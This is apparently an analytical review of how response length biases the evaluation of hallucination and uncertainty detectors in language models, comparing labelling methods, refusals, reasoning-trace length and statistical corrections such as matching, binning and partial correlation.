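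To decide which labels to trust, they collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers by the Qwen model. The two judge methods agreed best with the raters, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a requirement that the whole reference appear in the answer. These three methods also gave more stable rankings of the uncertainty methods than the other labeling methods did.

Recall does not penalize extra words because its formula ignores them. However, a model can exploit this by listing several answers, and even without doing so, a longer response has more chances to contain the reference answer by accident. This would bias the labels in favour of long answers instead of against them.

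The human ratings also have a limitation. They are good evidence about the core answer but weaker evidence about the rest of the response. Raters had to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge or looking anything up. They could accept extra detail if it did not contradict the reference. An answer with the right date and an invented detail could therefore pass, and long answers have more room for invented details.

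### Re-scoring six detectors

Janiak and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which uses real search queries. The models answered with either no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or five (few-shot). The researchers labelled the answers for correctness once with ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

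Besides perplexity and semantic entropy, the detectors included two that measure activations. Eigenscore measures how much the activations vary across several sampled answers. Effective rank, or eRank, measures how many dimensions the activations of one response effectively occupy. A response of L tokens can occupy at most L dimensions, so longer responses can have a higher eRank.

The table gives zero-shot AUROCs for two of the six combinations of model and dataset, along with each detector's correlation with response length.

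| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE | Llama, TriviaQA: judge | Correlation with length, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 | −0.42 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
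| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Response length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 | | |

Under ROUGE labels, response length outperformed all six detectors on every dataset when Mistral answered zero-shot. Under judge labels, the AUROC of response length on NQ-Open was 0.30 lower. The AUROCs of Eigenscore and eRank also fell sharply, as expected for scores that follow length so closely.

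Janiak and colleagues' headline result is that performance fell by up to 45.9%. That figure comes from perplexity, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the difference by the lower value, whereas dividing by the starting value gives a drop of 31%. Neither percentage is ideal, because an uninformative detector has an AUROC of 0.5 rather than zero. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

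ROUGE labels did not inflate every result. With Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity and semantic entropy both did better under judge labels than under ROUGE labels, which would be expected if ROUGE's errors were mostly random with respect to these scores. For Mistral, the AUROCs under the two kinds of label had a correlation of only 0.55 across all detectors and datasets.

The accuracy figures help explain why Mistral's results changed more. On NQ-Open, 7.8% of its zero-shot answers were correct by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge, so the ROUGE threshold rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted. With five examples in the prompt, Llama's answers were closer in format to the reference, and its accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% by ROUGE and 29.2% by the judge. In that setting, the AUROC of response length fell only from 0.761 to 0.686 when the labels changed.

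The correlation between perplexity and length is harder to interpret. It was strongly positive for Llama on these questions, but Vashurin and colleagues found that perplexity fell with length for the same model on translation, summarisation and mathematics. The sign evidently depends on the task and the model, so a correction developed on one dataset may do harm on another.

For Mistral the correlation was negative, which should have lowered perplexity's AUROC under labels that mark long answers wrong. Yet perplexity's AUROC under ROUGE was 0.852. The researchers may have chosen the direction of each score after seeing which one worked better. That would explain why none of the AUROCs in their tables is below 0.5, even though some detectors are close to chance. In that case, 0.852 would mean that low perplexity predicted a "wrong" label, the opposite of what the detector is meant to show.

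Janiak and colleagues also changed length directly by repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no facts, but it lowers ROUGE precision. For example, a correct three-word reply to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.5. Giving the same reply twice lowers the score to 0.29, so it is labeled incorrect. The table shows how the AUROC under ROUGE labels changed.

| Dataset | Original | One repetition | Two repetitions | Four repetitions |
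|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The increase is likely because only very short correct answers are still labeled correct after several repetitions. The label then mostly reflects the original answer's length, which a length-dependent score can easily predict. This experiment is the clearest evidence that measured performance can improve without any change in what the answers claim.

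### Does length still predict errors under better labels?

The two studies appear to disagree about length when a judge labels correctness. The length baselines rank last in Santilli and colleagues' results. Janiak and colleagues found that the length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. The mean length of ten sampled answers had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75.

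They also tried the standard deviation of the ten lengths, which reached 0.81 for Llama on TriviaQA but was close to chance in some of Mistral's results. Besides verbosity, this score is partly a crude measure of disagreement between samples, because ten different answers usually vary in length while ten identical answers don't.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing a rank with an AUROC. A baseline can have an AUROC of 0.65 and still rank last if the other detectors are better. Its rank also depends on which detectors are included, and only two of Janiak and colleagues' detectors, perplexity and semantic entropy, clearly match those in the other study. Averaged over the three datasets, semantic entropy beat response length for both models and both kinds of prompt. Perplexity beat length for Llama but lost to it for Mistral.

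For a third result, Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several judge models and prompts and counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three. Answer length did so in 31% of settings and perplexity in 12.5%, compared with 21% expected by chance. Length therefore does not always rank last under judge labels. It did in one of the studies, and several differences between them could explain why.

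Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence". Under this instruction, a right and a wrong answer to the same question may differ in only one word. Janiak and colleagues asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", which allows either a bare name or a rambling explanation. In a sample of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Mistral's wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as its right ones. Some of that difference may be real evidence of error, since a model may elaborate more when it does not know the answer.

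**Datasets and models.** Both studies used TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SQuAD, and Santilli and colleagues also used SimpleQA. On SQuAD, Santilli and colleagues gave the models the passage that contains the answer, while Janiak and colleagues made them answer from memory. Mistral 7B v0.3 is the only model in both studies.

Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a one-word answer, so counting it as a hallucination can make length look better at detecting hallucinations. With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 questions on NQ-Open and 924 of 4,150 on SQuAD. Refusals made up about 27% of the answers labeled wrong on each dataset. If every refusal were longer than every right answer, excluding refusals would lower the AUROC of length from 0.69 to 0.57 on both datasets.

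That is the largest effect refusals could have there, and refusals cannot explain the results for Mistral on TriviaQA. Mistral refused only 11 questions in the few-shot test, yet length had its highest AUROC in the study, 0.73. Santilli and colleagues probably counted refusals as wrong too, because their raters could choose only between "equivalent" and "not equivalent". The studies may differ more in how many refusals they contain than in how they label refusals.

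The studies used different judge models with different prompts. If GPT-4o-mini was more likely than the Qwen judge to mark long correct answers as wrong, length would look like a better predictor of errors in Janiak and colleagues' study. Their human check doesn't rule this out. People reviewed 200 answers and rated about a quarter of those the judge had marked as hallucinations as correct. The sample was weighted toward cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

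Running Mistral with both prompts and both judges would distinguish between most of these explanations. On current evidence, the difference in prompts seems the most likely cause, because the prompt directly controls how much answers can vary in length.

### What judge models get wrong

Both groups recommend judge models over word overlap, and the judges' agreement with human ratings supports this. But a judge can also have a length bias. Santilli and colleagues plotted judge verdicts against length and saw no dependence, but their plot contains only 150 answers on which all four human raters agreed, and those are likely to be the easier cases.

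Valjakka and colleagues found that judges can penalise longer responses when their instructions treat anything unsupported by the reference answer as a hallucination. Reference answers are short, and a correct response often fails under these instructions because it adds true information that the reference lacks. They tested seven judge models with such instructions, and then with instructions to fail an answer only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim.

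With the stricter instructions, GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 144 of 300 answers by a Mistral model and wrongly passed none. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.02, almost no agreement beyond chance. With the other instructions, it wrongly failed 40 and wrongly passed 17, and kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. The same instructions produced very different labels from two of the strongest judges in the test, so a judge's general ability does not guarantee good labels.

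To check that the additions were responsible, Valjakka and colleagues removed them from a set of answers and ran the judge again with the strict instructions. The share of correct answers that the judge wrongly failed dropped from 52.9% to 23.2%. They did not report how these errors relate to length, but removing additions shortens an answer. A judge with strict instructions can therefore recreate the mutual bias it was supposed to avoid.

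The better instructions did not help every judge. Llama 3 8B had handled simple test cases correctly, but when judging the same Mistral answers, it wrongly passed 117 and wrongly failed only 2.

Judges also vary from run to run and from prompt to prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, this variation can give a detector's AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many reported differences between methods. Choosing the most favourable labelling method has a bigger effect. It raised the share of settings in which perplexity was among the best three methods from 12.5% to 44%, and the share for answer length from 31% to 56%.

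They recommend computing the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little. Averaging reduces errors that differ between judges but not errors they share, such as a tendency to mark elaborate answers wrong. High agreement between judges doesn't rule out shared errors either. Janiak and colleagues found kappas of 0.85 to 0.94 between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 on their three datasets, but two models from one company may well make the same mistakes. Where the task allows it, an exact test avoids the problem, such as the unit tests Ielanskyi and colleagues used for code.

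Shared errors are most likely when the same model both judges the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score. For example, a model that has learned a wrong date may give a low risk score to an answer containing that date and then, as the judge, accept it. Suppose half of all answers are right and the risk score has no relation to truth. If the judge accepts the 10% of wrong answers with the lowest risk scores, the measured AUROC is 0.59 instead of 0.5.

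Giving the judge a reference answer should make such errors rarer, and Santilli and colleagues expect the errors to do limited damage because they are infrequent. Training can also introduce the problem. They trained one of their probes on labels from the same Qwen judge they later used to evaluate it. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the probe can learn to predict them and score higher as a result.

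### Refusals and expressed uncertainty

Researchers disagree about how to treat refusals, which are neither right answers nor false claims. Janiak and colleagues group them with hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), which describes a hallucination detector, groups refusals with correct answers so that admitted uncertainty does not count as a confident error. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) excludes refusals.

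This choice alone can reverse a result. Suppose a model gives 40 right answers, 40 wrong answers and 20 refusals. The right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, and every refusal is longer than any answer.

| Treatment of refusals | AUROC of response length |
|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 0.67 |
| Excluded | 0.50 |
| Counted as right | 0.33 |

The same would happen with any score that is unusually high for refusals. A detector could have a good AUROC because it recognises refusals, which are obvious to readers, and still miss the confident errors that readers cannot spot themselves.

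Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for separate reporting on these grounds. They tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, asking two models each question in many different wordings. They labelled a question "expressed uncertainty" if the model never answered it correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. Seven detectors based on uncertainty gave these questions an average score of 0.61. The average was 0.54 for questions the model always answered wrongly and confidently, and 0.43 for those it answered wrongly at first but correctly when they were worded differently.

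When the researchers told the model it could say "I don't know", most of the persistent confident errors moved into the uncertainty category. The detectors missed half of the remaining confident errors, compared with about a third before. A single error rate would not show this change.

These results need some caution because the scores varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of about 0.2, so the differences between the averages do not hold for every method. The categories also apply to questions rather than individual responses, so the response that a detector scored may have been confidently wrong even if the model expressed uncertainty in another wording. In that case, a high score was useful.

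The argument for separate reporting doesn't depend on those averages, and most researchers seem to accept it in principle. Of 24 hallucination researchers who answered Kim and colleagues' survey, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

Separating refusals also seems practical. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a Gemini judge that distinguished refusals from hallucinations agreed with human labels on all 200 examples checked. Agreement was 83% on a harder sample, which used three possible labels and included questions whose answers were ambiguous or changed over time. Recognising a refusal is apparently much easier than deciding whether an answer is right, so researchers can count refusals reliably even when their other labels are uncertain.

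## When length is real evidence of error

Length still predicts errors when the labels are better, as Janiak and colleagues' results with a judge model showed. A model may write more when it is unsure, and every extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake. A detector that responds to length may therefore be using real evidence of error, which correcting for length would remove.

### Four roles for length

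Whether to correct for length depends on why length and errors are correlated. The table shows four possible reasons, with arrows showing what influences what. The AUROCs come from invented examples, explained below. The last column compares only responses of equal length, the simplest correction for length.

| Role of length | Diagram | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
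| Shared cause | score ← length → labelling error | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Step toward error | uncertainty → length → error | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Proxy for difficulty | length ← difficulty → error | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Common effect | surprisal → length ← difficulty → error | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The earlier example of mutual bias is the shared-cause case. Length itself was the score, and the labelling method marked every long correct answer as wrong. Correcting for length is right here because it lowers a misleading 0.83 to 0.50.

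Now suppose that a model rambles when it is unsure. It makes 5 claims when sure and 20 when unsure, is unsure half the time, and gets 2% of its claims wrong in either case. About 10% of the short responses and 33% of the long ones then contain at least one error, so a score that detects the model's uncertainty predicts which responses contain errors with an AUROC of 0.68. Correcting for length by comparing responses of equal length would be wrong here, because uncertainty leads to more errors only by making responses longer, and the correction would hide the score's real ability to find responses with errors.

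In the difficulty example, half the questions are hard. Answers to hard questions are long and wrong 60% of the time, while answers to easy ones are short and wrong 20% of the time. Length helps an operator decide which questions a person should check, so 0.71 is the right figure for that purpose. Length doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

Correcting for length can create a misleading signal when length is a common effect of unusual wording and question difficulty. Statisticians call this collider bias. Suppose that unusual wording raises surprisal, and that either unusual wording or a hard question makes an answer long. Half the answers have unusual wording, half the questions are hard, and the two are unrelated. The error rates are again 60% for hard questions and 20% for easy ones. Across all answers, surprisal then carries no information about errors.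 But a long answer with low surprisal must come from a hard question, so it is wrong 60% of the time, while long answers with high surprisal are wrong only 40% of the time. Among long answers, surprisal therefore has an AUROC of 0.41, and a researcher who reversed the score could report 0.59 for a useless signal.

A fall to 0.50 at equal length doesn't show whether length is a shared cause, a step toward error or a proxy for difficulty, because all three produce it. Using labels that don't depend on length rules out a shared cause, and comparing several answers to the same question can separate difficulty from the other two. Changing the length directly shows whether the score responds to it.

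### Longer responses contain more hallucinations

RAGTruth is a dataset of model-written summaries, answers and descriptions in which human annotators marked every passage that the source material contradicted or did not support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on RAGTruth responses from three small models. For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses with at least one hallucinated passage rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. The number of tokens in a response predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the uncertainty scores.

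People read and marked these responses, so the word-overlap bias cannot explain the result. However, a single marked passage makes the whole response count as hallucinated, and longer responses have more chances to contain one. If errors occurred at a constant rate per token, responses in the longest fifth would need to be only about six times as long as those in the shortest to produce the whole rise. Longer responses may therefore contain more errors even if their individual sentences are just as reliable. The dataset also mixes three writing tasks, which may differ in response length and error rate.

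Within each fifth, the AUROC of the token count averaged only 0.54 to 0.57. This is weak evidence on whether length is a real sign of error, because the token count varies little among responses in the same fifth.

Agnimo and colleagues report no consistent dependence of the uncertainty scores on length, and the pattern varied between models. With Mistral-7B, summed surprisal and a related score had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 across all five length groups. With both Llama models, these two scores were near or below chance. The AUROC of a score based on attention weights rose from 0.50 to 0.77 as Llama-2-13B's responses got longer, but showed no such trend for Mistral.

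Length can still distort results for an individual model, even when models share no common pattern. For Llama-2-13B, summed surprisal had an AUROC of 0.63 over all responses but was no better than chance among responses of similar length, so its apparent success came mostly from length. Perplexity, which is based on average surprisal per token, had an AUROC of 0.35. Hallucinated responses tended to have lower surprisal per token than faithful ones, so dividing by length tended to rank faithful responses as more likely to be hallucinated.

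How well length predicts error also depends on the task. On questions about things that don't exist, where the error is to answer instead of refusing, the token count had an average AUROC of 0.70, probably because an invented description is longer than a refusal. On long encyclopaedic answers, it was 0.49. The quality measure for those answers rewards up to 32 supported claims and penalises unsupported ones, so a longer answer can score higher or lower.

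### Wrong answers and long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a trace of their working before they answer, which gives length more room to vary. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia. The median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark.

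Those ratios combine all three models, so they could partly reflect a model that both writes more and makes more mistakes. But length also predicted errors within each model, with average AUROCs of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.68. The researchers excluded responses that hit the token limit, which removed some of the longest failures and probably made length look slightly less useful than it was.

Longer traces do not always go with worse answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had an average F1 score of 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest. Scores varied widely within each quarter, and the correlation between length and score was statistically significant for only two models and weak in both. The task is to find every causal relationship in a text, so more thorough reasoning may improve the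 score.

### Does length become informative only after reasoning training?

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, argue that the length of a reasoning model's trace indicates its uncertainty. They compared six reasoning models with their Qwen2.5 base models. For one of them, OpenThinker2-32B, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.73 across ten datasets. They found no useful signal in the base models.

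They also examined two other explanations, the first of which was difficulty. They tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty, and found that length still predicted errors better than chance among questions with the same rating. This only partly controls for difficulty, because questions with the same rating can differ in how hard they are for a particular model.

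The second was a quirk of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO divides each response's contribution to training by its length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B model with GRPO and with a variant that omits this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The effect was small in this experiment, but it does not require the quirk.

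Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes the main conclusion. The study covers eight models, counting two Qwen3 models twice because each ran with reasoning switched on and off. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with open-ended answers, length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93. The average was 0.872 for the four reasoning models and 0.878 for the four others. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the relationship, and reports that this prediction failed.

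Althoubi accepts both sets of results and attributes the difference to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, and the earlier study relied mainly on knowledge and multiple-choice questions. Format probably also explains much of why length's AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500. Two of those four are multiple choice, while on AMC, which like MATH-500 is open-ended mathematics, length reached 0.965.

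Format does not fully explain the results, because trace length in the earlier study had an AUROC of 0.81 for OpenThinker2 on TriviaQA, which has free-form answers but requires no mathematics. Whether a model writes out its working may matter more. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem. A model without reasoning training might answer a trivia question in a few words, which would leave little variation in length to use as a signal. This would explain both sets of results.

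The MATH-500 comparison has other weaknesses:

- The highest AUROC came from Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning training. Google's technical report on Gemma 3, however, describes reinforcement learning with rewards for solving mathematics problems.
- The reasoning models got about 96% of answers right, so their AUROCs depend on few problems. Qwen3-8B with reasoning gave two or more wrong answers in eight attempts on only 25 of the 500. Length may mostly identify those hard problems, and not the wrong attempts at a given problem.
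- Some errors are responses that ran out of tokens, which are the longest of all. They have little effect on MATH-500, where excluding them would lower the AUROC for Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 0.87 to about 0.85. On AIME, a harder contest, responses without an answer made up 28% of that model's errors. No one needs a monitor to find those.

On this evidence, length can predict errors in mathematics even when a model doesn't produce the long reasoning traces that Devic and colleagues studied. Reasoning training may still be what makes length informative on questions that a model would otherwise answer briefly.

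### Is hedging just another measure of length?

The same two studies disagree about why length predicts errors. Devic and colleagues point to "forking" tokens such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token distribution usually has high entropy. For OpenThinker2, they counted how often the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy appeared in each trace. This count had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.73 for length, and its median correlation with length across datasets was above 0.8. In this account, uncertainty produces forking tokens, and traces with many of them are long.

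Althoubi interprets the correlation the opposite way and calls hedge counts "length wearing a semantic costume". For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 after Althoubi subtracted the part that length predicted.

Both accounts would produce that drop, so it can't show which one is right. If hesitation makes a trace longer, length is a step between uncertainty and error, and subtracting the effect of length also removes the effect of hesitation.

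A better test is whether wrong attempts contain more hedging than right attempts of the same length on the same problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) fits a regression that holds length, model and problem constant. On H-ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, wrong attempts had 0.44 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second set of tasks, the estimated difference was 0.82, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.33). Hedging therefore provides some information about correctness beyond what length provides, on at least one kind of problem.

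Hedging may add little information beyond length. Braun and colleagues counted the different words for doubt in each trace, and among traces of similar length this count had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59. As a refinement, *SELFDOUBT* suggests measuring how far explicit self-checking offsets the hedging in a trace.

### Lengthening a trace without adding information

Braun and colleagues also varied the length of traces directly. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning trace. They then filled the trace with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) at 100 different lengths, up to around 20,000 tokens, and placed the same answer after it. At each length, they checked that the model's most probable answer had not changed.

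| Score | How it uses the tokens | Effect of more counting |
|---|---|---|
| Summed surprisal | adds all tokens | rises |
| TokUR, which measures disagreement between slightly altered copies of the model | adds all tokens | rises |
| Mean surprisal and mean entropy | average all tokens | fall toward the value for counting |
| Probability of the first token | uses one token | almost constant |
| Alignment with "doubt" directions in the activations | uses the token that ends the trace | changes modestly, then levels off |

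In ordinary data, long traces often come with hard questions and an unsure model, so a score that rises with length could reflect any of the three. This experiment adds tokens while keeping the question, the answer and its correctness the same, so the added tokens must cause the change in score. Sums and means also move in opposite directions. The model cannot have become both more and less certain of the same answer, so the difference comes from the pooling rule.

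The experiment leaves open whether length is evidence of error in natural traces. A model may write 5,000 extra tokens because it is uncertain, but the experiment couldn't test this because researchers inserted the tokens. Counting is also much more predictable than reasoning, so mean surprisal could rise instead of falling when a model rambles. And the researchers checked only that the most probable answer stayed the same. Its probability may have changed, so part of the modest movement in the activation score could be a real change in confidence.

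When Braun and colleagues compared only benchmark responses of similar length, TokUR's AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.60, while mean surprisal's fell by less than 0.02. The results help explain this difference. Some of TokUR's drop came from removing the effect of the mechanical growth that the counting experiment exposed, and the rest may have come from removing real information about errors.

### Beating length or using it

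Readers of a detector's results should therefore check what its developers claim, because that determines whether the detector has to outperform length alone or may use length as evidence.

A score claimed to measure uncertainty should predict errors better than a token count does, and it should still work among responses of similar length. TokUR requires five passes through the model, yet its overall AUROC was only 0.01 higher than that of length, which requires no extra computation. The best score in the same study, U-Lens, multiplies the activation score by mean entropy. It beat length by 0.711 to 0.686 overall and by 0.693 to 0.524 among responses of similar length, so most of its performance does not depend on length.

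If the aim is only to catch errors, a monitor can use length like any other evidence. Devic and colleagues put trace length and the model's stated confidence on a common scale and added them. For the 32B reasoning models, the sum outperformed either one alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

Length can change for reasons unrelated to errors. If an operator tells a model to be brief, its wrong answers may become as short as its right ones without becoming any rarer. A monitor that relies on length would then miss errors it used to catch, so its operator would have to retest it after any change to the prompt, token limit or model.

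## Ways to correct for length and where they fail

Researchers can check in several ways whether a signal predicts errors only because it correlates with response length. The simplest is to report how well token count alone predicts errors on the same data, and the most demanding is to deliberately vary response length. The checks rest on different assumptions, so they can give different results for the same signal.

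### A worked example

Suppose a model writes thirty responses of three lengths, and the long ones are wrong more often.

| Length in tokens | Right | Wrong | Score A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

Score A is the squared length divided by 100, so it depends only on length. At every length, Score B is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for right responses and 1 for wrong ones. The next table gives the AUROC of each score under four checks, using expected values for Score B.

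| Check | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Score combined with length (length alone: 0.77) | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Only pairs of equal length | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| After subtracting a straight line fitted to length | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The raw AUROCs are almost identical, although Score A adds no information beyond length. Comparing only responses of equal length reveals this difference, because Score A ties on every pair and Score B does as well as before.

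Residualising, which means subtracting a fitted line, gets both wrong. Score A rises along a curve, and the best straight line through it predicts 0.67, 4.67 and 8.67 at the three lengths. The remainders are 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33, so the 20-token responses now look safest. They are wrong 30% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, so the leftover curve still predicts errors.

Score B has the opposite problem. Its average rises with length only because more of the long responses are wrong, but correcting with the line still removes that rise. On average, a wrong 30-token response scores 1 higher than a right 10-token response before the correction and only 0.4 higher after it.

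### Comparing with a length-only baseline

Althoubi recommends reporting the AUROC of length beside that of any new signal, because a signal that does no better than length may be measuring only length. This comparison takes little work, but it can make a signal look less or more informative than it is. Score B does slightly worse than length, yet adding it to length helps a great deal. A score that mixed length with a little real information could beat length even though most of its performance came from length.

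The length baseline should also get the same inputs as the detector. Eigenscore needs ten sampled answers. In Janiak and colleagues' results for Mistral with five examples in the prompt, it had an average AUROC of 0.694, about the same as the length of a single answer (0.693). The mean length of the ten samples scored higher, at 0.713. For Llama, Eigenscore beat the mean length, 0.747 to 0.721.

A plain token count can understate how well length predicts hallucinations, because risk does not always rise with length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of medical models that interpret chest X-rays, hallucinations appeared in 59% of the shortest fifth of responses, 35% of the next fifth and 97% of the longest. Ranking the five groups by their hallucination rate instead of their length raises the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.81.

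Part of that bend came from one model, BiomedCLIP, whose short outputs raised the rate in the shortest group. Length therefore also partly indicated which model had written the response. A study that combines several models needs a length baseline for each model as well as one for the whole set.

### Testing what a signal adds to length

A stronger check is to train one classifier on length alone and another on length plus the signal, then compare them on new responses. In the worked example, Score B raises the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86 and Score A adds nothing. In *HalluCXR*, a length-only classifier reached 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, question type and dataset stratum raised this only to 0.858.

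The test works only if the first classifier makes full use of length. If errors rise and then fall as length increases, but the classifier can represent only a steady rise, a signal that is a curved function of length will appear to add information beyond length. Giving the classifier separate length groups or a flexible curve reduces this risk.

Testing on new data, preferably from a different dataset, also matters. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on one mathematics benchmark and compared it with the best single signal, the agreement between sampled answers. The combination's AUROC was on average 0.012 higher across all five benchmarks, including the one used for training, but 0.0003 lower across the other four.

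A gain of zero still doesn't prove that the signal is uninformative, because length may be a step between uncertainty and error.

### Matching and binning

Matching selects right and wrong responses of similar length and discards the rest. Binning keeps all the responses but computes a separate AUROC within each range of lengths. Neither method assumes that the score changes linearly with length, but both need right and wrong responses whose lengths overlap. In the worked example, only 53 of the 221 pairs of right and wrong responses have equal length.

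Wide bins only partly correct for length. If the 10-token and 20-token responses share a bin, Score A's AUROC within bins rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Token count also performed slightly better than chance within Agnimo and colleagues' fifths, so a score correlated with length would have had a small advantage there too.

Dividing responses into narrow length bins leaves few in each. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a detector called the Latent Critic had AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 in each quarter of the data when sorted by length. Length alone is unlikely to produce such high values in every quarter. But length still varies widely within the last quarter, from 174 to 854 characters, and the AUROC among the longest tenth of outputs was 0.865 ± 0.080. The margin is wide because there were only 31 such outputs, so the detector's performance on long outputs is uncertain.

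*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) used matching to study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages found by a search system. Four models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters wrote faithful answers to questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD, then wrote versions with one unsupported change, such as a different name, date or number. Ansari and Agrahari matched the two groups within ranges of word count, which left 746 to 2,208 answers for each combination of model and dataset.

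| Data | Length alone | Perplexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched answers, range over eight combinations | 0.500–0.530 | 0.811–0.908 | 0.824–0.911 |
| RAGTruth, average of four scoring models | not given | 0.584 | 0.643 |

The combined score includes perplexity, two other measures of token probability, and the distance between numerical representations of the answer and the passages. The near-chance results for length show that the matching worked, so length cannot explain perplexity's high AUROC on the same answers.

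However, this guarantees little on other datasets. RAGTruth's 875 answers contain errors that models made on their own, and perplexity barely beat chance on them. One likely reason is that the matched set contains edits made on request. A model that has read the passage will usually give a wrong date in an answer a low probability, whereas models have often given a high probability to the mistakes they make unprompted. The scoring models also did not write the RAGTruth answers, so their perplexity did not measure the writer's uncertainty.

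The result reversed when the models received only one passage and the researchers labelled naturally occurring errors. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD. With two passages, both values rose to about 0.76. The Qwen figure for one passage is imprecise because only seven of the 100 answers were supported, but its 95% interval (0.07 to 0.40) is still below chance. Ansari and Agrahari suggest that a model without the decisive passage answers from memory and assigns high probability to its unsupported answer. Matching on length does not correct for this change in what perplexity indicates.

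### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the straight-line effect of a third. For a signal s, an error label e and a length ℓ, the partial correlation of signal and error with length held fixed is

(r_se − r_sℓ r_eℓ) / √((1 − r_sℓ²)(1 − r_eℓ²)),

where each r is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. If signal and error correlate at 0.30, signal and length at 0.60, and error and length at 0.50, the result is zero. The signal then has no linear relation to errors beyond what length explains.

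Researchers have to hold the right quantity fixed. With the same three correlations, the partial correlation between signal and length with *correctness* held fixed is 0.54. Researchers would use that number for a different question, whether the signal follows length for reasons unrelated to correctness.

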